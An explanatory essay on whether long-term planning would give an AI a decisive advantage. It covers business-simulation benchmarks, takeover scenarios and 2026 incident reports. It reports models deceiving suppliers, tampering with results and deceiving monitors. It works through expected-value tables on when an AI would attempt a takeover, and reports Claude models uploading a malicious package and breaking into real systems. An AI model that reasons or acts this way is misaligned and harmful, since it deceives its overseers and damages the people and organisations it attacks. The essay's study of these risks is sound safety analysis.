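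Andon Labs found that the most successful models worked steadily all year and bought products at good prices, by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Neither requires a long-range forecast. Nobody has calculated the best possible result, so the scores can be used to rank the models but not to measure how far each falls short of it.

But a newer model doesn't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than the older Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model suspected that it was in a test and remembered reading about how the simulation set its prices. It made poor use of this knowledge, ordering in small lots, missing wholesale discounts and bargaining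 weakly.

The models earned less when they competed. When Andon Labs had three models run vending machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 to $10,530, and its lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from 56% to 30%. It still won three of the four games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier competition in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

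Some of the profit also came from dishonesty. In the September tests, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers. A real supplier could stop deliveries or go to court, so these methods might work less well outside a simulation, especially with a long-term supplier.

Results with real customers have been much worse. Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025, and it lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the autumn of 2026, Andon Labs let three of the newest models start real online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each model launched five, with $1,000 and a bank account for each and no human help. All 15 lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me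 a Million-Bench* give these figures:

| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 models lost money, and the one that lost least sold nothing. Each had just over three days to find customers for an untested idea, which left little time to learn from a failed advertisement or try something else. In the vending simulation, a model has a year to learn which products sell and to replace a bad supplier.

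## Whether long-term strategy would give an AI a decisive advantage

Three days of trading is weak evidence of how well an AI system could run a company for ten years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argued that even an AI with far better cognitive skills than any person would have little advantage as a chief executive. For the same reason, they doubted that an AI could seize control of the world by superior strategy. They added that an AI trying to take over would face people with AI tools of their own, a point the six premises leave out.

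### What loss of control would require

Barak and Edelman assume that AI systems will one day far outperform people in many fields, and they call such systems powerful. In their view, these systems could escape human control and destroy much or all of humanity only if two hypotheses were true:

1. There will be a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In some important fields, an AI will need long-term goals to be powerful.

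Under one definition, an AI has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation, in retrospect, of what the AI did. The goal is long-term if it requires planning on the scale of a world takeover, over a long time and among many other people. Raising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and choosing shares to hold for a week are short-term goals, because people can soon judge the result on its own merits.

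Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that AIs with long-term goals will exist, but they doubt that only such AIs will be powerful. If people can get nearly as much from short-term systems that write software, find security holes and design medicines, an AI with plans of its own has no overwhelming lead over people using those systems.

One commenter objected that AIs with long-term goals might have only a mild advantage, about as much as 50% more computing power would give them, and that almost everyone might use them anyway. An AI trying to take over would then face few people who still relied on short-term systems. Others reply that an AI could do great harm without better long-term plans, but that is a separate dispute.

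The main argument against the second hypothesis is that skill brings diminishing returns as the horizon lengthens. Forecasting skill stops helping at the prediction horizon, and Barak and Edelman expect strategy to follow the same pattern. They think an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer without AI tools, but that an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

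Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how it would improve something measurable, but people make the decision. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody can summarise, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of a vast tree of possible replies. The strategy succeeds only if the company sticks to it, so the board has to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

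A board could also judge an AI by its record, as chess players do with programs they don't understand. But a chess program can play thousands of games in a day, while a ten-year strategy produces one result in ten years. An AI would probably have to earn trust first through decisions with quicker results. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested in reply to the essay that an AI could also pose as a person, or direct a human front who enjoyed the money and status.

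### Swedish test scores and the value of a good chief executive

For evidence that leadership depends less on cognitive skill than some other professions do, Barak and Edelman use tests that Swedish men took for military service. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched the scores to the men's later occupations:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (kronor) |
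|---|---:|---:|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership. If it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean, but heads of large firms score below doctors, although they earn three times as much.

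But the same table shows that chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, as does their pay. Larger firms involve more people and probably longer plans, so if returns to this kind of ability fell steadily as plans got longer, scores and pay should fall as firms grow.

Selection is another problem. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, which are closely related to test scores, while boards look for many other qualities. Suppose large firms hire the one man in a thousand best suited to the job, and suitability has a correlation of 0.25 with the test score. These men average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, but only about 0.85 (0.25 × 3.4) on the test, which is the Swedish figure. Yet in this example each extra standard deviation on the test makes a man more suitable by the same amount, with no diminishing returns.

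If that relationship continued far beyond the human range, a mind about 14 standard deviations above the mean would match these leaders through test ability alone. Nobody knows whether it would continue. In replies to readers, Barak and Edelman said they couldn't rule out a sudden change at, say, an IQ of 1,000, but saw no evidence for one.

A study of more than a million Swedish men gives some support to each side. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer reported in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018) that the median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability and the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, other personal qualities and height. Men with better scores ran larger companies and earned more. However, for every head of a large company, there were more than a hundred managers who had a better combination than the median head but never got such a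 job.

Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, because companies that pay so much could presumably hire them. But high pay doesn't show that ability makes a large difference. In a 2008 model, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%. For a firm worth $100 billion, that is still $16 million, so companies may pay a great deal for a tiny improvement. The estimate assumes that pay reflects ability, and it compares only people near the top of the human range.

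Other researchers have tried to measure the effect of individual executives directly. In 2003 Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who moved between companies, and found that differences between individuals explained part of the variation in investment, borrowing and profits. But in 2013 Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons such as death or ill health, and found that company policies changed no more than usual afterwards. Boards may therefore hire people whose style fits changes they already want.

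Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) avoided that problem by studying Danish companies whose chief executives were hospitalized. Profits fell, and the absence of other senior managers had no similar effect. This is good evidence that companies need their chief executives, but losing one for a few weeks is different from replacing one with somebody better. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence about how valuable superhuman ability would be in the job.

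### Does chaos defeat long-term plans?

Kosoy mainly objected that the essay misapplies chaos theory. In many chaotic systems that stay within fixed limits, such as the weather, every starting state eventually leads to the same distribution of outcomes. But resources and technology have kept growing instead of settling into a fixed distribution. Physical limits must eventually stop this growth, but Kosoy thinks humanity is so far from them that an AI would have ample room to plan better than people over the long term.

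An advantage doesn't have to fade with time and can become more reliable, though very slowly. Suppose two companies start with equal value, and one has a better plan that raises its annual growth by one percentage point. Luck changes each company's value by about 20% a year, independently of the other's. The company with the better plan has a 57% chance of being ahead after 25 years and a 64% chance after 100.

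The example assumes that the better plan keeps working, which Barak and Edelman would dispute. Growth also doesn't make the future predictable. Share prices have no fixed level to return to, and today's price still affects the price years later, yet investors find it extremely hard to predict which shares will do best. So Kosoy's objection removes one reason to expect returns to skill to disappear, but it doesn't show that those returns are large.

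Barak replied that the future has a predictable part and a chaotic part. The predictable part can keep growing, but a fairly simple rule describes it best. The chaotic part is noise in the long run. He added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, and cited theorems about functions of yes-or-no inputs.

Suppose an outcome depends on whether the number of true statements in a list of ten is even or odd, and a planner has a 10% chance of misjudging each one. The planner predicts the outcome correctly only 55% of the time, because each mistake reverses the answer. If the outcome depends instead on whether most of about a hundred such statements are true, the planner is right about 80% of the time, because most mistakes don't change the answer.

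This supports Barak's doubts about elaborate plans in which every countermove matters. But the rule with a hundred inputs is much less affected by noise than the one with ten, so using a lot of information isn't in itself the problem. A better planner could look for plans that still work when some of its beliefs are wrong. Even a simple rule can be very hard to discover. Barak and Edelman observe that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, although undergraduates can now learn it. A planner that found such a rule would have an advantage until others learned it.

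Kosoy also doubted that the world divides neatly into a simple trend and noise. Many processes happen at once, some over seconds and others over centuries, and the faster ones influence the slower ones. A planner can start with the slow processes and then choose faster ones to fit them. For example, a city that wants fewer cars in 30 years can decide where people should live, build railways to those places, and adjust the timetable every few months without predicting who will catch which train.

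This method works if the details of the fast processes mostly average out, but works badly if one small event, such as an assassination or a very close election, can redirect the slow process. People already plan railways this way, so the method would give an AI an advantage only if the AI chose better slow targets or corrected its course more skilfully. Kosoy had begun to formalise the idea, but neither she nor Barak measured how much a better planner could gain from it.

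Barak then proposed calling a strategy purely long-term if progress on short-term measures couldn't explain it. The city's plan doesn't qualify, because officials can check each year how much track they have built and how many people use it. An AI adviser could recommend the plan and people could follow it. This supports Barak's argument that people with short-term AI could keep up, provided they choose the right measures.

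Kosoy thought choosing them would often be difficult. Her example was defending computers, where people would have to specify exactly what counts as preventing an attack. Barak answered that security researchers already catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and that attackers and defenders would both have AI. Kosoy accepted that hacking was an especially bad example for her argument, but pointed out that even a formally verified program can fail because of an unexpected hardware fault. The problem is worse outside software, because nobody can formally verify that a defence against a biological attack is foolproof.

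### Why skill may matter most at middle horizons

Barak and Edelman draw the skill needed for the best possible forecast as rising until the prediction horizon, where a simple baseline becomes just as good. Another commenter agreed that prediction gets harder with time, but thought that the skill needed usually keeps rising, and that the *benefit of extra intelligence* peaks at intermediate timescales.

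Suppose errors double every two days until they reach 100%, when a forecast is useless. One forecaster starts with an error of 10% and the other with 1%:

| Days ahead | Less precise forecaster | More precise forecaster | Difference (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| 6 | 80% | 8% | 72 |
| 10 | 100% | 32% | 68 |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Two forecasters, one more precise than the other, both make good forecasts at first and useless ones after two weeks. The more precise forecaster's advantage is largest at about a week, roughly when the other's forecasts stop being useful.

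The planning horizon at which a better planner gains most depends on who is competing. If the accuracy of human political forecasts falls to chance after about five years, a much better forecaster could have its largest advantage over people at around five years, which most companies would call long-term. Returns would diminish only beyond that. If premise 4 is right that a superior planner cannot remove much of the uncertainty, such a forecaster is not possible.

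The commenter's claim that the skill needed keeps rising is harder to assess. Once a forecast contains no information beyond the historical average, extra skill can't improve it. But a forecast that seems to have reached that point may still have room to improve. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a given day three months ahead, but they can sometimes predict a wetter season by measuring the temperature of the Pacific. The commenter argued that even very chaotic systems usually contain structure that isn't obvious, and that building good heuristics takes intelligence too.

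This also suggests another explanation that fits the Swedish scores. If extra intelligence helps most at middle horizons, medicine and law would attract and reward it more than politics does, even if better planning would still help politicians.

### Long-horizon training since 2022

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. As of 2022, this had worked poorly outside games and other simple settings. Barak and Edelman also warned that the useful training signal may shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, 37% of attempts succeed over 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 succeeds over 1,000 steps.

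Developers can make progress by lowering the chance that the system ruins the attempt at each step. By the same formula, a system with a 0.1% chance of doing so completes 37% of the 1,000-step tasks. Developers can also reward intermediate results or let the system correct its mistakes.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that a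 new model had reached about 12 hours by early March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Barak and Edelman also expected limits on how far AI could improve through better software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest.

These results count against the essay's pessimism about reinforcement learning much more than against its argument about strategy. Designing a bridge may take a person thousands of hours, yet Barak and Edelman call it a short-term task because engineers can check the design. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes how demanding a task is for a person from how long an agent must remember what it has done and recover from errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes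 that the benchmark tasks leave out incomplete information, limited resources and coordination among several agents, all of which a strategist must handle.

AI has progressed fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) attributes much of its success in software to developers being able to copy and reset the environment and test the results automatically. Barak and Edelman had given our inability to reset the real world as a reason to expect slower progress there. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models still did worse on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests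 of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Barak and Edelman also argued that AIs trained on short-term objectives would not reliably develop long-term goals. A commenter replied that developers might encourage such goals by accident. If they penalise an AI when they later discover that it tampered with its results, they favour honest systems, but also those that plan further ahead to avoid getting caught.

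Barak has since worked on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argued that humanity can survive a superintelligence that doesn't share its aims, so he still held the essay's general conclusion. In 2022, he and Edelman noted that the essay was closer to his views than to Edelman's.

### AI chief executives in simulated companies

Researchers can now test AI chief executives directly, at least in simulations. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, gave each model $1 million and 500 simulated days to run a software company. The model had to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. It couldn't see how satisfied customers were or what they would pay, and competitors and the economy kept changing. Each model had three attempts:

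| Chief executive | Final cash, best attempt | Bankruptcies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | not reported |

The simple rules kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. They beat every model, but Chen and colleagues had tried many versions in the simulator and reported the best one, which a person starting a real company couldn't do.

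Better models still earned far more than weaker ones over 500 days, so returns to skill had not run out. The two strongest Claude models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three weaker models, and spent more of their advertising money where it worked best. Chen and colleagues estimate the maximum possible earnings at roughly $2.2 billion. That figure assumes charging the highest prices customers would accept, which the models couldn't see, so it is closer to what a planner with perfect information could earn than to what the best policy could earn without it. Nobody knows how much of the gap between the models' earnings and that figure better planning could close.

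The task was hard for reasons besides its long horizon. In a 50-day version, every model finished with less money than it started with, although 50 days may be too short for a new company to recover what it spends on finding customers.

Simple rules did less well in *CEO Arena* (2026), where eight models and a rule-based chief executive competed in the same markets. The rules came fourth out of nine and never went bankrupt. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested how well models allocated a company's money. Human experts scored $152.2 million and the best model scored $78.8 million. Only 16% of the models' attempts lasted to the end. The best model was small but scored 4.9 times as much as a far larger model from the same family, so general ability didn't predict success there.

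The weak results fit Barak and Edelman's prediction about AI chief executives, but not their explanation. The experts and the simple rules did better in the same simulations, so the models failed at things that were possible despite the limits of prediction. Later models may correct these failures.

None of these tests pits an AI against people with AI tools, which is the contest Barak and Edelman consider decisive. There is a precedent in chess, where a person working with a program could consistently beat a program playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared in 2017, presumably because the person would no longer add anything.

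## Which AI takeover scenarios depend on a superior plan

Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could take over by planning better than people over many years. Even if they are right, an AI might take over in some other way. Premise 6 is that takeover requires a decisive advantage in planning, and one plausible route that doesn't require that advantage would refute it. Published takeover scenarios vary widely in how much planning they require.

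### A secret plan that has to work the first time

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, gave an example of how a sufficiently powerful AI could kill everyone. The AI gets unwitting people to make something for it in a laboratory, uses the result to build more advanced machinery, and finally makes a weapon that strikes everywhere at once. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, because a very intelligent AI might think of something better.

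A computational physicist replied in 2023 by going through the plan step by step. The AI would have to deceive its helpers, design a machine that could build a better one, design a weapon that worked on every kind of human body, and coordinate its use worldwide. Almost every step requires accurate predictions about a complicated physical system, and the band gaps of crystals are hard to predict even when the equation is known. The physicist thought the deception would be easy but doubted that an AI could do the rest with almost no experiments. He or she estimated a greater than 99% chance that at least one step was infeasible.

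That figure is based on guesses about each step. The steps also aren't independent, since an AI that could design the first machine would be more likely to manage the second. The physicist accepted that other plans might be feasible, and doubted that a real AI would choose this one.

An AI could run experiments to learn some of what it couldn't predict, but these would take months or years, and people might notice them. A laboratory worker might become suspicious, or an early version of the weapon might go off too soon. Even the planning could attract attention. If a system spent half its computing power on secret work, it would be slow at its official job, and engineers might investigate or replace it.

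Premise 6 is most convincing for plans like this, because they need both superhuman predictions and luck. Small chances of failure add up, as in the ten-step plan that succeeded only 35% of the time, and the AI may not get a second attempt once people are alert. Until the last step, surprises mostly hurt the AI, because people who discover the plan can shut the system down and look for others like it. If the weapon works, though, they can't repair the damage.

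### A lead in technology or speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one of his scenarios, an AI improves itself, prepares in secret and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Its advantage could come from better technology or hacking skill as well as better strategy.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is easier to predict than the path to it, just as a spectator can be sure that a top chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison works only if skill decides a conflict with humanity as reliably as it decides a chess game. In poker, Libratus was clearly better than its human opponents, but it was almost certain to finish ahead only over many thousands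 of hands. A technological lead could make a single conflict more like chess by reducing the role of luck.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes such a path in detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 doing its research at about 60 times human speed. Agent-4's goals differ from the company's, and it secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests. Staff find evidence of this, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government, then runs factories that produce a million robots a month. It makes a deal with a rival Chinese AI, and the two AIs create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

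Little of the takeover in *AI 2027* requires long-range prediction. Agent-5 responds to events, and people give it more power because it is useful. Its political methods are ordinary lobbying and office politics, and *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist.

But the story does require superhuman ability elsewhere. Agent-4 has to deceive the company's monitors and make a successor serve its goals, though its developers haven't worked out how to make an AI serve theirs. It also needs the committee's vote, and in the alternative ending the company shuts it down. Uncertainty therefore matters most at a few human decisions, not at every step of a long plan. If people stop the system at one of those decisions, they can still repair the damage, but by 2029 it is too late. The public is surprised because Consensus-1 behaves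 well for so long that most people think the problem of controlling AI has been solved.

The need for physical industry may slow an AI takeover more than the difficulty of planning. In an online debate, one participant argued that an AI that destroyed civilisation would lose its own electricity within weeks, so it would first have to automate much of the economy. Another replied that a few robots could keep an AI running with solar panels and computer chips salvaged from houses, then rebuild industry slowly. They disagreed about how long people would have to react, which depends on factories and power supplies as well as intelligence.

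An AI system with a lead over people may also not have one over other AI systems. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is set in a world where two companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. A system with a one-month lead has less time to prepare, and its rivals might help people stop it or might join it, as the Chinese AI does in the earlier story.

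### When uncertainty deters an attempt and when it encourages one

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it expects to gain more power by seeming trustworthy. Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". Consensus-1 waits even longer, since each delay makes it more likely to succeed.

Waiting can also be risky. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It has a 30% chance of success now, so an immediate attempt is worth 30. In a year its chance would be 80%, but its developers might replace it before then, which it also values at 0. If the chance of replacement is r, waiting is worth 80(1 − r):

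| Chance of replacement within a year | Value of waiting | Better choice for the AI |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | 72 | Wait |
| 50% | 40 | Wait |
| 62.5% | 30 | No difference |
| 80% | 16 | Attempt now |

A takeover attempt that would probably fail is a bad choice for a system that expects to stay in use, but a good one for a system that expects its developers to replace it soon. AI companies now replace their models every few months, which could encourage such attempts. But a system that expected its successor to share its goals would lose little by being replaced, so it would have less reason to hurry.

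Developers could discourage a risky takeover attempt by offering the system something for cooperating. The amount needed depends on how the system values resources. If it values them in proportion to their amount, a 30% chance of controlling everything is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 30% share. If the value it places on a share grows with the square root of that share, a guaranteed 9% would be enough, because √0.09 = 0.3. The offer would work only if the system believed that people would keep their promise.

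The system may also be unsure how good the security around it is. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100, a failed one 0, and cooperation 40, and the system's chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. An attempt is worth 30 on average, so the system cooperates. If it could test the security first, it would make an attempt whenever the chance was 50%, and its average result would rise from 40 to 45. Developers who keep their safeguards secret would therefore deter this system. But if cooperation were worth only 20, the system would attempt a takeover unless it learned that the security was strong, so secrecy would make an attempt more likely.

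A system's chance of taking over also depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If a safeguard stops 93% of attempts, a system that can make ten independent attempts has about a 52% chance of getting through at least once. If people shut it down after the first failure, its chance is 7%.

These calculations assume that the system judges its chances correctly. The optimizer's curse suggests that a system comparing many takeover plans would tend to overestimate the best-looking one, and might act too early. A failed attempt could warn people, but it could also do great harm. *AI 2027* is fiction, and nobody knows whether a real system would weigh its options this way.

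### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn and spend less, so companies would have less reason to make what people want.

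Governments would change for similar reasons. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, and one with automated police and armed forces would no longer need people who might refuse its orders. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use the money to lobby against restrictions. If the government supported the people who lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government just as it was becoming less dependent on them. Many would also stop learning skills they expected AI to replace, which would make the changes harder to reverse.

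No AI or person has to plan any of this. A manager who gives a department's work to AI needs to know only that the AI does the work better or more cheaply this year. Suppose a tenth of the economy consists of companies that let AI make their decisions, and they grow by 8% a year while the rest grow by 3%. After 50 years, they make up 54% of the economy, even if no other company copies them. This result comes from many small advantages adding up, so it counts against premise 5 as well as premise 6.

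Such a change could leave people rich for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people live on investments or government payments but gradually lose influence over the economy. In the more extreme version, they can't afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. If AI systems came to make most of the important decisions and people could not regain control, that would be a takeover even though nobody had intended it.

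Uncertainty doesn't protect people here as it does against a secret plan, because no AI has to predict the result. But the scenario is itself uncertain, because it is a long-range forecast about economics and politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that voters and governments won't respond strongly enough. People have more time to correct mistakes than in a sudden takeover, and could preserve much of their influence by keeping enough shares in AI companies or taxing those companies heavily enough.

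Kulveit and colleagues suggest noticing the problem in time by tracking AI's share of the economy, how many major business decisions it makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and caused by many agents. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, because there may be no single dangerous system to fix.

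Limits on AI would be expensive, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The public would be the most surprised, perhaps when a strike or an election failed to change anything. By then, repairing the damage could require the economic and political power that people had lost.

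### Many systems that tamper with the results

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that people find hard to understand because large numbers of fast, expert AI systems run so much of it. In a reply to Barak and Edelman's essay, he also describes how such systems might escape control without being better than people at long-term planning.

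A business that uses AI to write software can reward the AI when a reviewer approves of the code, or when the software later produces good results. Judging by results often works better, especially if the reviewer can't follow the code. But it also rewards an AI for making the results look good by deleting records of faults, faking user reports or misleading the people who check. Each of these is a short-term task. If AI systems throughout the economy did this at once, people could lose the ability to tell which systems were working properly, and AI systems that checked other AI systems might be unreliable too.

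Penalties for tampering can quickly favour systems that plan ahead to avoid them. Suppose 95 of 100 systems tamper carelessly, and the other five tamper only when nobody will find out. If each round of checks removes 80% of the careless systems, 19 of them remain after one round and about four after two. The five careful systems then make up more than half of those left. Better checks reduce this problem only if they also catch the careful systems.

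Christiano's rough guess in 2022 was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using much the same methods. One commenter objected that businesses would have a strong reason to prevent it, since an AI that hides faults harms its owner as a dishonest accountant does. Another replied that businesses might settle for making the visible problems disappear, much like the overuse of antibiotics, which helps each patient now but makes bacteria harder to treat later.

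Uncertainty makes tampering easier to hide, because a false report can pass for an ordinary error when results are noisy. It also makes tampering harder to sustain. If each act has an independent 5% chance of exposure, people have a 99.4% chance of discovering at least one of a hundred acts. They are therefore likely to get warnings, and can repair the damage if they fix the cause. If they only train the systems to stop producing visible failures, people who trust the measurements will face a larger surprise later.

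This scenario and the gradual one are the strongest evidence against premise 6, because neither depends on an AI that plans much better than people do. Neither has happened, and both could turn out to be wrong, but they mean that the premise is not a safe basis for ruling out takeover.

### Harm from misjudgement in 2026

An AI can also do harm without a long-term strategy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises, not attempting a takeover. They had to retrieve a piece of secret information called a flag. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

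The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public site from which people install most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that the internet was real.

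Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw individual pieces of the original evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but it reasoned in a way that favoured continuing the task.

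The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded it was using a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the attack was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue.

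Even a sincere belief in the simulation would not have justified these attacks. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a system is simulated, values retrieving the flag at 1, and counts breaking into a real company as a harm of 100. The attack then gains at most 1 and has an expected harm of 10. It would make sense only if the model were more than 99% sure that the system was simulated. A planner can therefore do great damage by treating a probable guess as a fact.

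Anthropic found no single cause. Many training environments are simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in one when unsure. That assumption would usually be right during training but could be dangerous elsewhere. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do in the real world.

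In a separate exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

In the four incidents from September's assessment, each model worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other systems or evade oversight. The incidents surprised outsiders who had no part in the exercises, as well as Anthropic, whose tests before release had not revealed that its models might behave this badly. The company could still notify the victims and add safeguards. The incidents show that a capable system with poor judgement can still cause harm, though not that an AI could take over.

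### Defenders have to guess too

One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. People who defend against AI systems therefore also depend on uncertain evidence, and a system's mistaken reasoning can mislead them.

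In *AI 2027*, officials plan for an AI escaping human control, but nobody is sure how to prevent an escape. They agree only on a way to shut down data centres in an emergency. When evidence against Agent-4 appears, the company must decide whether to act on warning signs that could be false alarms, while a Chinese competitor is just two months behind.

Waiting for proof that a model is plotting against its developers can be a mistake. Suppose 1% of models are plotting, and a test flags 90% of those models and 10% of the others. A flagged model then has a 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, chance of plotting. The alarm is probably false, but shutting the model down is still the better choice if a plotting model would do more than 12 times as much harm as the shutdown.

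Estimates like that 1% are hard to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk because the true risk might be zero, and they think the probabilities people give for it have no good basis. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that being very unsure about a danger doesn't justify ignoring it. Both objections are reasonable. Without a reliable estimate, defenders can't calculate the best level of caution, but they can still choose measures that work across a wide range of estimates, such as testing the emergency shutdown before they need it.

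Defenders also have to judge how long their methods will work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI under control through monitoring, audits and ordinary computer security. The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects much more capable systems to defeat them. It thinks today's controls are useful mainly because they give people time to find better ones.
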